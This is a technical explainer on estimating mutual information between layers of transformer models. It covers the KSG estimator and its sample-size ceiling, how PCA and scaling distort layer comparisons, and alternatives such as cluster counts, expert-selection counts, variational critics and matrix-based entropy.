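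Injectivity is weaker than it may sound. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not strictly invertible, because normalisation and attention map many different vectors to the same output. They are invertible only on restricted inputs, such as the sequences of real tokens that Nikolaou and colleagues consider. Distinct states can also be too close to tell apart in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. The true MI is the same at all three depths, but a method that cannot resolve differences below 0.1 would give estimates that increase with depth.

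### Pooled, single-token and noisy states

Averaging a text's states over its tokens usually doesn't change the flat value, since different texts nearly always have different averages. The main exception is the embedding layer, where averaging discards word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average embedding. This is true even in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token, because it adds the same position vectors to both sentences.

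Keeping only the last token has a larger effect. Before the first attention sublayer, that token's state contains no information about the rest of the text. Suppose that half of 20,000 texts end in a full stop and the others are spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens, in a model that does not add position vectors at this point. The embedding then has an entropy of 4.1 nats, which is also its MI with every later layer, while pairs of later layers still have an MI of 9.9 nats. The true matrix has a boundary at 0→1 only because attention has started to bring in context. The classification token that BERT places at the front of every text has the same embedding for all texts, so the MI between that embedding and every later layer is zero. Murphy notes that the corresponding token in a vision transformer also starts out identical for every input.

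Most estimators, including the nearest-neighbour ones, instead assume that the states are samples from a smooth distribution. Under this assumption, a single token's state at one layer no longer determines its state at the next, because the update also depends on other tokens. An averaged state doesn't determine the next layer's averaged state either, because the updates are non-linear, and PCA discards further directions. The MI can then be finite and differ between pairs of layers. But the smooth distribution is an idealisation of a finite set of texts, and the MI depends on how much fine detail is smoothed away.

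Adding noise makes this choice explicit. Suppose layer B is an exact copy of layer A, which has 50 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1. If we add noise to every coordinate of B, the MI is 115 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 230 nats when it has a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise also brings back the scale problem. If layer B doubles every state before we add noise of 0.1, the MI rises from 115 to 150 nats, even though the network has only rescaled the states.

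Adding noise is easier to justify if the network is trained with it. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small image classifiers with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the networks made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. A level of 0.1 therefore made the MI finite and barely affected performance. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, obtained finite values with dropout, a training method that randomly disturbs units, as long as the disturbance is continuous. They argue that in a deterministic network, the estimation method determines the estimated values.

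In Murphy's noisy version of GPT-2 small, noise limits how much information each sublayer can read from the residual stream. The model stayed close to the original as long as these limits added up to more than about 10,000 nats. GPT-2 small reads the stream 25 times, so this total averages about 400 nats per read. That figure is an upper bound, not a measured MI, but it is more than 40 times the most a nearest-neighbour estimator can return from 20,000 texts.

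### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers had already argued for several years over whether estimated MI reflects the information in a network or the geometry of its activations. According to information-bottleneck theory, a good classifier keeps the information in the input that it needs to predict the label and discards the rest. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted the estimated MI between the input and each hidden layer of a small network during training. The estimate first rose and then fell for a long time, and they linked this "compression" to the network's ability to handle new examples.

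Other groups could not reproduce the pattern reliably. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, surveyed 20 studies and marked five as finding no compression and nine as having mixed results. He also judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation stronger than the evidence for one.

Goldfeld and colleagues explained much of the disagreement. The original experiment used 4,096 equally likely inputs, and the networks' true MI with the input stayed at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. The estimates fell because the researchers had sorted each unit's activation into bins, and inputs of the same class had moved into the same bins. With small enough bins, the estimates stayed near 8.3 nats throughout training. The experiments had measured clustering, a real change in the network but not a loss of information.

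Geiger illustrates the effect with 512 inputs in four equal classes. If the bins are larger than the gaps between classes, most inputs share one bin and the estimated MI is close to zero. If each class falls into its own bin, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. If nearly every input has its own bin, the estimate approaches ln 512, or about 6.2 nats. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as enlarging the bins.

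Proponents of the compression claim continued to defend it. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) accepts that the true MI is infinite and uses noise or binning to get finite values. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several more reports of two training phases, but acknowledges that bin size strongly affects the curves. Both positions are compatible with Geiger's conclusion that many of these plots show geometric compression, in which activations shrink or cluster.

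The dispute was about inputs and layers during training, but the same problem arises for pairs of layers in a trained model. It also means that the data-processing inequality cannot be used to check the estimates. Under this inequality, if layer 3 depends on layer 1 only through layer 2, layer 1 cannot share more information with layer 3 than with layer 2. Geiger argues that estimates need not satisfy the inequality. In a transformer, even the true MI between single-token states need not satisfy it, because attention lets information bypass the recorded token. An increase in MI with distance between layers could therefore be an estimation error or a real effect of attention.

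### How the KSG estimator works

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) introduced the KSG estimator, which needs no bins. Its main idea is that if two layers are strongly dependent, texts close together at one layer will also be close together at the other.

The state of text *i* is xᵢ at the first layer and yᵢ at the second. The estimator uses *N* texts and a number of neighbours *k*.

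1. Join the two states of each text into one point, zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The distance between two joint points is the larger of their distances at the two layers, so two texts are close only if they are close at both.
2. For each text, find the distance εᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour in this joint space.
3. Look at the first layer alone and count the other texts closer to xᵢ than εᵢ. Call this number nₓ(i). Do the same at the second layer to get n_y(i).
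4. Put the counts into the formula, where the angle brackets mean an average over all texts:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

The digamma function ψ(n) is almost equal to ln n for large n. It starts at ψ(1) = −0.577 and follows ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so ψ(2) is 0.423 and ψ(3) is 0.923. Using ψ instead of the logarithm corrects for the random variation in neighbour distances.

If the layers are unrelated, a text's neighbours at one layer are scattered at the other. The distance needed to find *k* texts that are close at both layers is therefore large, so the counts are large and the estimate is low. If the layers are strongly dependent, the counts are small and the estimate is high.

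The formula comes from the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). Kraskov and colleagues measure the distance to the k-th neighbour in the joint space and use it to estimate all three entropies. The terms that contain distances and volumes then cancel, which leaves only the counts. Estimating each entropy from its own k-th neighbour distance would leave errors that do not cancel, because that distance is much longer in the joint space than at either layer alone.

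A small invented example has five texts, one number per layer, and k = 1.

| Text | x | y | Nearest joint neighbour | ε | nₓ | n_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 16 | E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 12 | 14 | D | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Texts A and B are 1 apart at the first layer and 4 apart at the second, so their joint distance is 4. No other text is nearer to A. At the first layer, B and C are strictly closer than 4 to A, so nₓ is 2. At the second, no text is strictly closer than 4, so n_y is 0. Text A contributes ψ(3) + ψ(1) = 0.346. The other four texts contribute 0.846, −0.154, 0.846 and −0.154, and the five contributions average 0.346. Since ψ(5) is 1.506, the estimate is −0.577 + 1.506 − 0.346 = 0.583 nats.

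If we shuffle the second layer's values to 6, 16, 1, 14 and 5, the estimate falls to −0.483. True MI is never negative, but an estimate from a few samples can be. In simulations with many distributions, Kraskov and colleagues found that the average estimate for independent variables was zero within statistical error, though they had no proof of this.

Kraskov and colleagues also describe a second version, which uses a separate neighbourhood width for each layer instead of one distance for both. It counts the texts within each width and estimates the mutual information as ψ(k) − 1/k + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ) + ψ(n_y)⟩. The two versions usually give similar results, but Kraskov and colleagues recommend the second for very high dimensions.

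### Layers on different scales

Although true MI does not depend on scale, the first version of the estimator does. In the earlier doubling example, suppose layer A is a 50-dimensional standard Gaussian. With 20,000 texts, k = 3 and Euclidean distances within each layer, a text's third-nearest neighbour is typically about 7 away at A and 14 away at B, so the joint distance is about 14. Almost all other texts are closer than that at layer A, because distances between random points from this Gaussian cluster around 10. The count nₓ is therefore almost 20,000, and the estimate is close to zero even though each layer determines the other exactly.

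Smaller changes of scale also affect the estimate. If layer B lengthens every state by 4.5%, the average growth per layer in the middle of GPT-2 XL, the estimate in this example falls from 9.0 to roughly 7 nats. Kraskov and colleagues suggest rescaling both variables to unit variance before estimating, which fixes the problem here. The second version of the estimator returns nearly its maximum value with or without rescaling.

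### The ceiling

The estimate has an upper limit that depends only on *N* and *k*. Of a text's *k* nearest joint neighbours, k − 1 are closer than the k-th. Their distances at each separate layer must also be below εᵢ, because the joint distance is the larger of the two. Both counts are therefore at least k − 1, and each digamma term in the average is at least ψ(k). Substituting this minimum into the formula gives:

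Î ≤ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − 2ψ(k) = ψ(N) − ψ(k)

For 20,000 texts and k = 3, the limit is 9.903 − 0.923 = 8.98 nats for the first version and 8.65 nats for the second. The table shows the first version's limit in nats.

| Texts | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 9.2 |

Many plausible relationships between layers have a true MI above these values. The two Gaussian layers from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9 in each of 50 coordinates, have a true MI of 41.5 nats. With 20,000 texts and k = 3, the largest estimate possible is less than a quarter of that. The sample would need about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ texts for the limit to reach 41.5 nats. A correlation of just 0.55 in all 50 coordinates already gives a true MI of 9.0 nats.

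Papers should therefore report *N* and *k* with any MI value. A value just below the limit shows only that the layers are strongly dependent. This estimator cannot produce a value above the limit when all distances are distinct, so such a value would suggest duplicate samples, different units or a different method.

### Strong dependence and local uniformity

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, turned the limit into a statement about sample size. For two variables, an estimate within an error e of the true value I requires:

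N ≥ C exp(I − e) + 1

The constant C lies between 0.37 and 1, depending on *k*. Each additional nat of true MI multiplies the minimum sample size by about 2.7, and ten additional nats multiply it by about 22,000. In simulations by Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, the sample size needed grew at the same exponential rate but was well above the bound.

This makes strong dependence harder to measure than weak dependence. It has little effect on tests of whether two variables are related at all, but neighbouring layers in a residual stream are strongly dependent by design, so they fall in the range where the estimator performs worst.

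The underlying problem is that, to turn neighbour distances into densities, the estimator assumes local uniformity, meaning that the density is constant throughout the small box containing a point's *k* nearest neighbours. When two variables are strongly dependent, the points lie in a thin diagonal strip that leaves most of the box empty. If the strip fills 1% of the box, the estimator understates the joint density 100-fold, which lowers the mutual information estimate by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. More data shrink the box until it fits inside the strip, but the amount needed grows with the strength of the relationship because the strip becomes thinner.

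Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan's correction replaces the box with a better-fitting one. It runs PCA on each point's nearest neighbours, draws a rectangle aligned with the directions it finds, and compares the volumes. If V is the volume of the original box and V′ that of the rotated one, the corrected estimate is:

Î′ = Î − ⟨ln(V′/V)⟩

In the example above, V′/V is 0.01, so the correction adds back the missing 4.6 nats. Even when the density is uniform, a rotated rectangle will usually be somewhat smaller than the box by chance, so the method applies the correction only where the ratio is below a threshold. The threshold comes from simulations of uniform data and allows a false correction in about 0.5% of cases.

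The correction can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For a linear relationship among five variables with little noise, the original estimator had not converged after 100,000 samples, while the corrected one reached the true value with 100. The corrected estimator converged more slowly for a quadratic relationship in five dimensions, because it assumes that the data lie close to a straight line or flat sheet within each neighbourhood. On World Health Organization data, it estimated the joint dependence among three national indicators at 0.95 nats, compared with 0.14 for the original, but the true value is unknown.

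In *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), the same three researchers replaced the rectangle with a Gaussian fitted around each point, giving nearby samples more weight. The Gaussian can tilt and stretch to follow a strip, and the method needs no threshold. They proved that the estimator's bias disappears as the sample grows, if the neighbourhoods shrink slowly enough that the number of samples in each keeps growing. They report that the estimator matches others for weak relationships and does better for strong ones.

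Neither method is easy to apply to hidden states. Two layers with 50 coordinates each form a joint space of 100 dimensions. A rotated box in that space needs at least 100 neighbours to have nonzero volume, and with 20,000 texts, the hundredth neighbour may be too far away for the flat-sheet assumption to hold. Fitting a local Gaussian requires estimating 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances around every point.

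Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions even when the researcher knows the noise distribution exactly. Goldfeld and colleagues designed an estimator for networks with known Gaussian noise. Its error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size in any dimension, but is multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the number of units. For one of their small networks, the theory required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about 10% of the plotted range, but they found that the estimates were stable with 4 million.

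### Choosing *k*

With a small *k*, each local density is estimated from very few neighbours, so the mutual information estimate varies more from sample to sample. A large *k* averages out some of this variation but extends the neighbourhood into regions where the density differs, which increases the bias. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a *k* of 2 to 4 for most purposes. In their Gaussian tests, the average estimate depended mainly on the ratio k/N, so doubling both *k* and N left the bias about the same.

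The best *k* also depends on what the estimate is for. To test whether two variables are independent, Kraskov and colleagues suggest a *k* of up to about half the sample size, because the estimator seems to have no bias when the true MI is zero. *MIC*, a paper on clustering with mutual information by Kraskov and Grassberger (2008), advises a *k* of up to a tenth of the sample size when bias is not a concern, and *k* = 1 when avoiding bias matters most.

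For layer comparison, the effect of *k* on the limit is at least as important. With 20,000 texts, raising *k* from 3 to 10 lowers the limit by 1.3 nats. Entries near the limit fall by about that amount and entries near zero barely change, so the contrast between blocks shrinks. A boundary that appears at *k* = 3 but not at *k* = 10 may reflect real fine structure that the larger neighbourhoods blur, or it may be sampling noise. Repeating the analysis on new texts with *k* = 3 would help to tell these apart.

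### Repeated and overlapping texts

The estimator's derivation assumes that samples are drawn independently from one distribution. Exact duplicates are the most obvious violation. If every text appears four times and *k* is 3, the three nearest neighbours of each text are its own copies, at distance zero at both layers. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the estimator, warns that such duplicates can bias the estimate significantly.

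Kraskov and colleagues recommend adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to break ties between unrelated samples that share a value because of rounding. The noise does not help with repeated texts, because the copies are still each other's nearest neighbours. In the fourfold example, it would bring the estimate for nearly every pair of layers close to the limit, however the layers are related. It is better to remove the copies. An ordinary bootstrap resamples texts with replacement, which puts copies back in, so it is a poor way to compute error bars for this estimator.

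Overlapping passages cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a researcher cuts 200 documents into 100 passages each. Passages from one document share a topic, a vocabulary and perhaps whole sentences, so they may form a tight cluster at every layer. Knowing which cluster a passage belongs to at one layer then reveals its cluster at the other. This contributes ln 200, or 5.3 nats, to the mutual information even if the layers share no other information about the passage. With 2,000 documents, it would contribute 7.6 nats, so the result depends on how the researcher cut up the corpus.

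Treating every token as a sample has a similar effect, because tokens from the same text share most of their context. To avoid this, researchers can take one passage or token from each document, or exclude samples from the same document when finding and counting neighbours. Twenty thousand passages from 200 documents also give much less information about new documents than 20,000 separate texts would, so error bars should come from resampling whole documents.

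### When a biased estimate can still rank pairs of layers

Estimates that put the pairs of layers in the right order are enough for finding blocks, even if the MI values are inaccurate. Apart from sampling noise, the order will be right if the estimate rises steadily with the true value and follows the same curve for every pair. Using the same texts, *k* and number of dimensions for every pair makes this more plausible, as does staying well below the limit. If four pairs have true MIs of 2, 5, 12 and 40 nats, 20,000 texts may be enough to order the first two, but the last two will both be near the limit, and which comes out higher could depend on sampling noise.

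Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested how stable such rankings are. They took the 150 pairs of indicators with the highest estimated MI from the World Health Organization data, hid some of the samples and ranked the pairs again. With about 90% of the samples hidden, the rank correlation between the old and new orders (1 if they are identical) was 0.4 for the original KSG estimator and 0.7 for their corrected version. The test compares each estimator with itself, so it measures stability, not accuracy. It uses only strongly related pairs, so it is a fairly close match for neighbouring layers.

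Even far below the limit, the curve can differ between pairs because the shape of the distribution affects the bias. Kraskov and colleagues tested their estimator on a strongly skewed pair of variables. It failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on their logarithms, although taking logarithms does not change the true MI. Two layers could therefore hold the same information and still get different scores because one has a more skewed distribution.

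Massive activations could produce a whole block in this way. Suppose one such activation persists almost unchanged from layer 2 to layer 30, as in LLaMA2-7B, and varies more between samples than all the other coordinates together. It then determines which samples are neighbours at every layer in that range, so the estimated MI between these layers is near the limit, while their estimated MI with layer 1 is much lower. The matrix has a sharp boundary between layers 1 and 2 even if the true MI is equal for every pair. Standardising each coordinate would reduce this effect, as it does for KL divergence.

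A correct ranking is also not always enough, because many rules place a boundary based on the size of a drop in MI. If the true MI is 40 nats at most transitions and 15 at one, the estimates may all be close to 9, and the largest real change in the network could look no different from the rest.

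## Reducing dimensions and choosing another estimator

A kNN estimator needs some texts to lie much closer together than others, and in hundreds of dimensions they rarely do. Suppose a layer's states follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2. With 20,000 texts, a typical text's nearest neighbour is less than 10% closer than the average text. In 50 dimensions, it is about 30% closer. Researchers therefore compress the states first, usually with PCA, and the compression determines which information reaches the estimator. Some researchers use methods that don't rely on nearest neighbours, but several of these methods measure something other than MI between two layers.

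### What PCA keeps

Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu (2023) explain in *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction* that compression is hard to avoid because the number of samples needed to estimate entropy or MI, as with KL divergence, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the worst case, halving the error in 50 dimensions takes about 10¹⁵ times as many samples. When they studied a noisy classifier of handwritten digits, they kept only three or five PCA components. Zhang and Dong's 50 components are still a lot for a kNN estimator, especially since two layers together form a 100-dimensional space.

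PCA works in four steps:

1. Subtract the layer's mean state from every state.
2. Find the direction in which the states vary most.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and continue in the same way.
4. Keep the first 50 directions, called components, and replace each state with its 50 positions along them.

Researchers often judge the reduction by the share of total variance these components keep. *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off* (2022) offers some support for this, as it argues that for Gaussian data, the projection with the most variance also keeps the most information about the original vector. However, information about another layer may lie in directions with little variance.

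### How compression can create or hide a block

The data-processing inequality limits what any compression can do. If X is the state at one layer, Y the state at another, and f(X) a compressed version of X, then:

I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) + I(X;Y | f(X))

The last term is the information about Y that is in X but not in f(X). It can't be negative, so compressing either layer can lower the true MI but never raise it. This inequality always holds because f(X) depends only on X, whereas attention can break the corresponding inequality between layers, as explained above.

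Reducing dimensions can raise the estimate even when the true MI falls, because a kNN estimator is less biased in fewer dimensions. Keeping more components can also raise it. In *Predicting Through Generation* (2025), an MI estimate on one question-answering dataset rose from 0.593 with one component to 0.661 with ten and then levelled off. The plateau could mean that the remaining components add no information, or that the estimator can't detect what they add.

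PCA can change the pattern of blocks by removing more MI from some pairs of layers than from others. Suppose each of six layers stores two independent numbers, *u* and *v*, and the copies of each number in any two layers have a correlation of 0.99. Every pair of layers then has an MI of 3.92 nats, half from *u* and half from *v*. Suppose also that *u* has the larger variance in layers 1 to 3, and *v* does in layers 4 to 6. If PCA keeps one component per layer, it keeps *u* in layers 1 to 3 and *v* in layers 4 to 6. This creates a sharp boundary between layers 3 and 4, even though all six layers hold the same information.

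PCA can also hide a real boundary. Suppose layers 4 to 6 replace *v* with an unrelated number, while *u* has the largest variance everywhere. PCA then keeps only *u*, and the matrix becomes flat.

| True MI in nats | Same half, before PCA | Different halves, before PCA | Same half, after PCA | Different halves, after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA creates a block | 3.92 | 3.92 | 1.96 | 0 |
| PCA hides a block | 3.92 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

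Theory gives little assurance that compressing the vectors preserves their MI. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) proves that compression loses little MI if a decoder can accurately reconstruct both original vectors. But the proof assumes that a small change in one vector changes the likelihood of the other only slightly. Neighbouring layers of a residual stream come close to violating this assumption because each layer nearly determines the next.

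### One large direction among 768

Suppose a layer's states have a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 767. The total variance is 1,767, and the top 50 components keep 1,049 of it, or about 59%. Almost all of that comes from the first component, which accounts for 57% of the total, while the other 49 add less than 3%.

Those 49 components are also arbitrary. Since 767 directions have the same true variance, PCA picks the ones that happen to vary most in the sample. With 20,000 texts, the measured variances of the 767 directions would range from about 0.65 to 1.43 by chance, so a plot of them would show a smooth decline that looks like real structure. Repeating the analysis with new texts would give 49 directions that overlap with the old ones by only about 6% on average.

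Compression also gives the large direction more influence over distances. That direction's share of the average squared distance between two texts rises from 57% in the original space to 95% after PCA. Two texts can then be close neighbours only if they have similar values in that direction, whatever else the layer represents.

Greenewald and colleagues' guarantee for PCA doesn't cover this case. They add Gaussian noise to the states because, without it, dropping even a low-variance direction can change the entropy by an unlimited amount. Their error bound grows with the total variance that PCA discards, which is 718 here. The bound also requires a gap between the variances of the last component kept and the first one dropped, but here that gap is zero.

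### Standardising and whitening

If the large direction is one of the 768 coordinates, standardising gives every direction a variance of 1. PCA then keeps 50 arbitrary directions, which together hold 6.5% of the variance, and probably loses most of the direction that used to dominate.

If the large direction instead points equally along all 768 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 2.3. Standardising divides every coordinate by the same number, so the large direction still has 1,000 times the variance of the others. Standardising therefore works well for massive activations, which sit in a few fixed coordinates, but not for every dominant direction.

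Whitening rescales the principal components so that each has a variance of 1. If the researcher whitens the 50 components after PCA, the large direction's share of the average squared distance falls from 95% to 2%. The 49 arbitrary components then almost entirely determine which texts are neighbours. Whitening all 768 directions before PCA is worse, because every direction then has the same variance and PCA can't rank them.

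Whitening the components is reversible, so it does not change the true MI, but it can greatly change the estimate. It also removes differences in scale between layers, which helps the first version of the KSG estimator. Neither the whitened nor the unwhitened analysis is always right, so a boundary that appears in both is more credible. Researchers can also remove the few dominant coordinates and run PCA on the rest.

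### Separate or joint PCA

Fitting PCA separately to each layer keeps the directions that vary most in that layer, so different layers end up in different coordinates. This affects KL divergence but not true MI. Separate PCA can still affect MI because it may keep different information from two layers, as in the example with *u* and *v*.

A joint fit pools the states from all layers and finds one set of components. It would keep both *u* and *v* if allowed two components, but layers with longer states influence the choice more. In GPT-2 XL, where states grow by about 4.5% per layer, the variance at layer 41 would be about 24 times that at layer 5. The components would therefore suit late layers best, and early layers could seem poorly connected to the rest because PCA had discarded more of their information. Rescaling each layer to the same total variance before pooling reduces this problem.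 Subtracting each layer's mean also helps, since some components could otherwise capture only differences between the means, which carry no information about the texts.

Another option is to learn the compression. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024), neural networks compress two variables so that each can predict the other, which favours the information they share. The networks train on half of the samples and the MI estimate uses the other half, so that overfitting does not create false dependence. Greenewald and colleagues split their samples for PCA in the same way. However, a learned compression can also lose information, and a 12-layer model would need 66 fits, one for each pair of layers, which may not all succeed equally well.

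An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, can follow curved structures that PCA flattens. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) compares the two methods on synthetic data with 5,000 samples. The autoencoder gave better MI estimates on curved data. The difference was fairly small on most datasets but large on one built to be highly curved.

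### Which tokens to keep

The directions PCA finds depend on whether each sample is a single token's state or the average over a text's tokens. Suppose one direction reflects the text's topic, with the same value for every token in a text and a variance of 1 across texts. Another reflects individual words, with an independent value for each token and a variance of 100. If every token is a sample, the topic direction has about 1% of the combined variance. Averaging over 300 tokens reduces the word direction's variance to 0.33, so the topic direction's share rises to 75%. A boundary between blocks may therefore reflect a change in how layers handle topics if the states were averaged, or individual words if they were not.

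The last token suits models that predict the next token, because only that position has access to the whole text. But its state also depends on which token it is. In a corpus where most texts end in a full stop, the state may represent punctuation more than content, and in some models full stops have massive activations.

Using all tokens raises the KSG ceiling by 5.8 nats for 20,000 texts of about 320 tokens each, although it adds no new texts.

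The first token can dominate an all-token analysis. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on the first token of each 300-token text and 0 elsewhere, while the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The first coordinate then has a variance of about 3,300, or 81% of the total, but it carries only 0.02 nats of information because it only indicates whether a token comes first. Excluding the first token removes this direction and discards one token in 300. In models that also have massive activations on delimiters, the researcher needs to exclude those tokens too.

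### Counting cluster labels

Replacing each state with a label avoids the need to compute distances between high-dimensional states. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, did this to compare three training objectives: translation, predicting the next token, and filling in masked tokens as BERT does. They gave all three models the same architecture, training data and starting parameters.

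They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and recorded each occurrence's state at every layer. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort each layer's states into 10,000 clusters. Replacing each state with its cluster number let them count how often each cluster occurred with each token. They put these observed frequencies into the MI formula to get what is called a plug-in estimate.

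Voita and colleagues measured the MI between a token's state and the identity of the input token, not between two layers. This MI fell with depth in the next-token model and fell less in the translation model. In the masked-token model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. They interpreted this as the model first encoding context and then reconstructing the token.

The same method could compare two layers by counting pairs of cluster labels, but the counts would be sparse. Two sets of 10,000 labels form 100 million possible pairs, 20 times the number of samples. If the labels were unrelated and all clusters were the same size, the plug-in estimate would be about 3 nats instead of zero, because most observed pairs would occur only once and look like perfect associations. Under the same conditions, the estimate for Voita and colleagues' token comparison would be about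 1 nat. Shuffling the labels and repeating the count would measure this bias for actual data.

The bias also depends on choices that vary between studies. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) applied the method to a recurrent network with up to 1 million samples and 1,000 clusters. With equal clusters on both sides, unrelated labels would give an estimate of about 0.6 nats. The paper also repeated the analysis with randomly sampled words instead of the most frequent ones, which is a useful check because rare words may behave differently.

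Dominant directions are also a problem for clustering. K-means uses Euclidean distance, so one large direction can determine the clusters just as it determines nearest neighbours. Voita and colleagues switched from MI to canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear relationships, to compare layers because they considered MI hard to estimate.

### Counting expert selections

Some models already produce discrete choices at each layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied these choices in gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts for each token at every layer. They were mainly interested in privacy, and trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of tokens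 from the expert selections alone.

Nuriyev and Kulp also computed a plug-in estimate of the MI between the selections at each pair of layers. Layers 1 to 7 had high MI with each other, while the middle layers, particularly around layer 11, had lower MI with both early and late layers. They suggest that these are distinct routing regimes.

This method needs no PCA, clustering or scaling. But each layer has 35,960 possible selections, so two layers have about 1.3 billion possible pairs. Even the 100 million tokens that Nuriyev and Kulp used to train the decoder could cover at most 8% of those pairs. The bias is probably much smaller than that suggests, because the model uses some selections far more than others. Nuriyev and Kulp use the MI values mainly for qualitative comparison.

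The MI between two layers also can't exceed the entropy of either layer's selections. The entropies average about 6 nats per layer, out of a possible 10.5, and vary with depth. A layer with unusually low entropy would look weakly connected to every other layer, even if the other layers' selections predicted its own perfectly. Dividing each MI value by the smaller of the two entropies would test for this.

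A boundary in routing may also not correspond to a boundary in the hidden states. Each layer has its own router, so two layers could hold the same information but divide it among their experts differently. The routing MI is only a lower bound on the MI between the hidden states, because each selection depends solely on the router's input state.

### Training a critic to estimate MI

Variational estimators replace distances with a small neural network, called a critic, that learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. To compare two layers, a researcher would train the critic to give a high score f(x,y) when x and y come from the same text and a low score otherwise. The best-known version, MINE, uses this bound:

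I(X;Y) ≥ ⟨f(x,y)⟩ over matching pairs − ln ⟨exp f(x,y)⟩ over mismatched pairs

A better critic brings the right-hand side closer to the true MI. InfoNCE instead trains the critic to identify the true partner of x among K candidates. Its estimate can't exceed ln K, which is the score for always choosing correctly. A third method, CLUB, fits a model of how y depends on x and gives an upper bound on the MI if the model is accurate.

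In *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on a 12-layer vision transformer to compare ways of adapting it to new tasks by inserting trainable vectors. On a dataset of bird photographs, they estimated the MI between each layer's input and the image, and between each layer's input and the image's label, but not the MI between two layers. In the deeper layers, their adaptation method reduced the MI with the image and increased the MI with the label by more than the standard method did.

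They took several precautions that would also help when comparing layers. They standardised each layer, used the same critic architecture throughout, trained it for up to 5,000 steps per layer, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They also warn that MINE can vary a lot between runs and that InfoNCE can saturate. With their limit of 1,024 candidates, InfoNCE saturates at about 6.9 nats, which is below the KSG ceiling for 20,000 texts with k = 3.

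False boundaries could also appear because the critic learns some relationships more easily than others. If two layers have a simple linear relationship and another two have an equally strong but more complicated one, the second pair may score lower after the same amount of training. Training the critic for longer or making it larger should narrow the gap if this is the cause.

When Xiao and colleagues shuffled the labels, the estimated MI with the label fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the original estimate was not an artifact of the critic. The test is weaker evidence that an estimator can detect real dependence. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (2019) reports zero MI between BERT's average states and random labels, but it also reports values close to zero for the real labels of three tasks at nearly every layer, until the model was fine-tuned on each task. The shuffle test doesn't show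 whether the original states lacked this information or the estimator failed to detect it. Adding a known signal to the states and checking whether the estimate rises would help distinguish these cases.

### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of states spreads across different directions. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the matrix of dot products between all pairs of states. Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the amount of spread in one independent direction, and the measure is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues divided by their sum.

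In the example with one large direction, the entropy is about 3.6 nats, equivalent to 35 equally important directions. Without the large direction, it would be 6.6 nats, equivalent to all 767 others.

Skean and colleagues apply the measure to the tokens of one text, which shows how varied the tokens are, and to the average states of many texts, which shows how distinct the texts are. They found a pronounced dip in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and milder changes in BERT. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) describes a similar shape in two newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy starts high, drops sharply after the first layer, and rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it starts high, falls, and rises again to a peak at layer 28.

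The dip could come from a block of layers that compress information, or from massive activations, which could produce much the same curve by adding one dominant direction in the middle layers. Repeating the calculation without the affected tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

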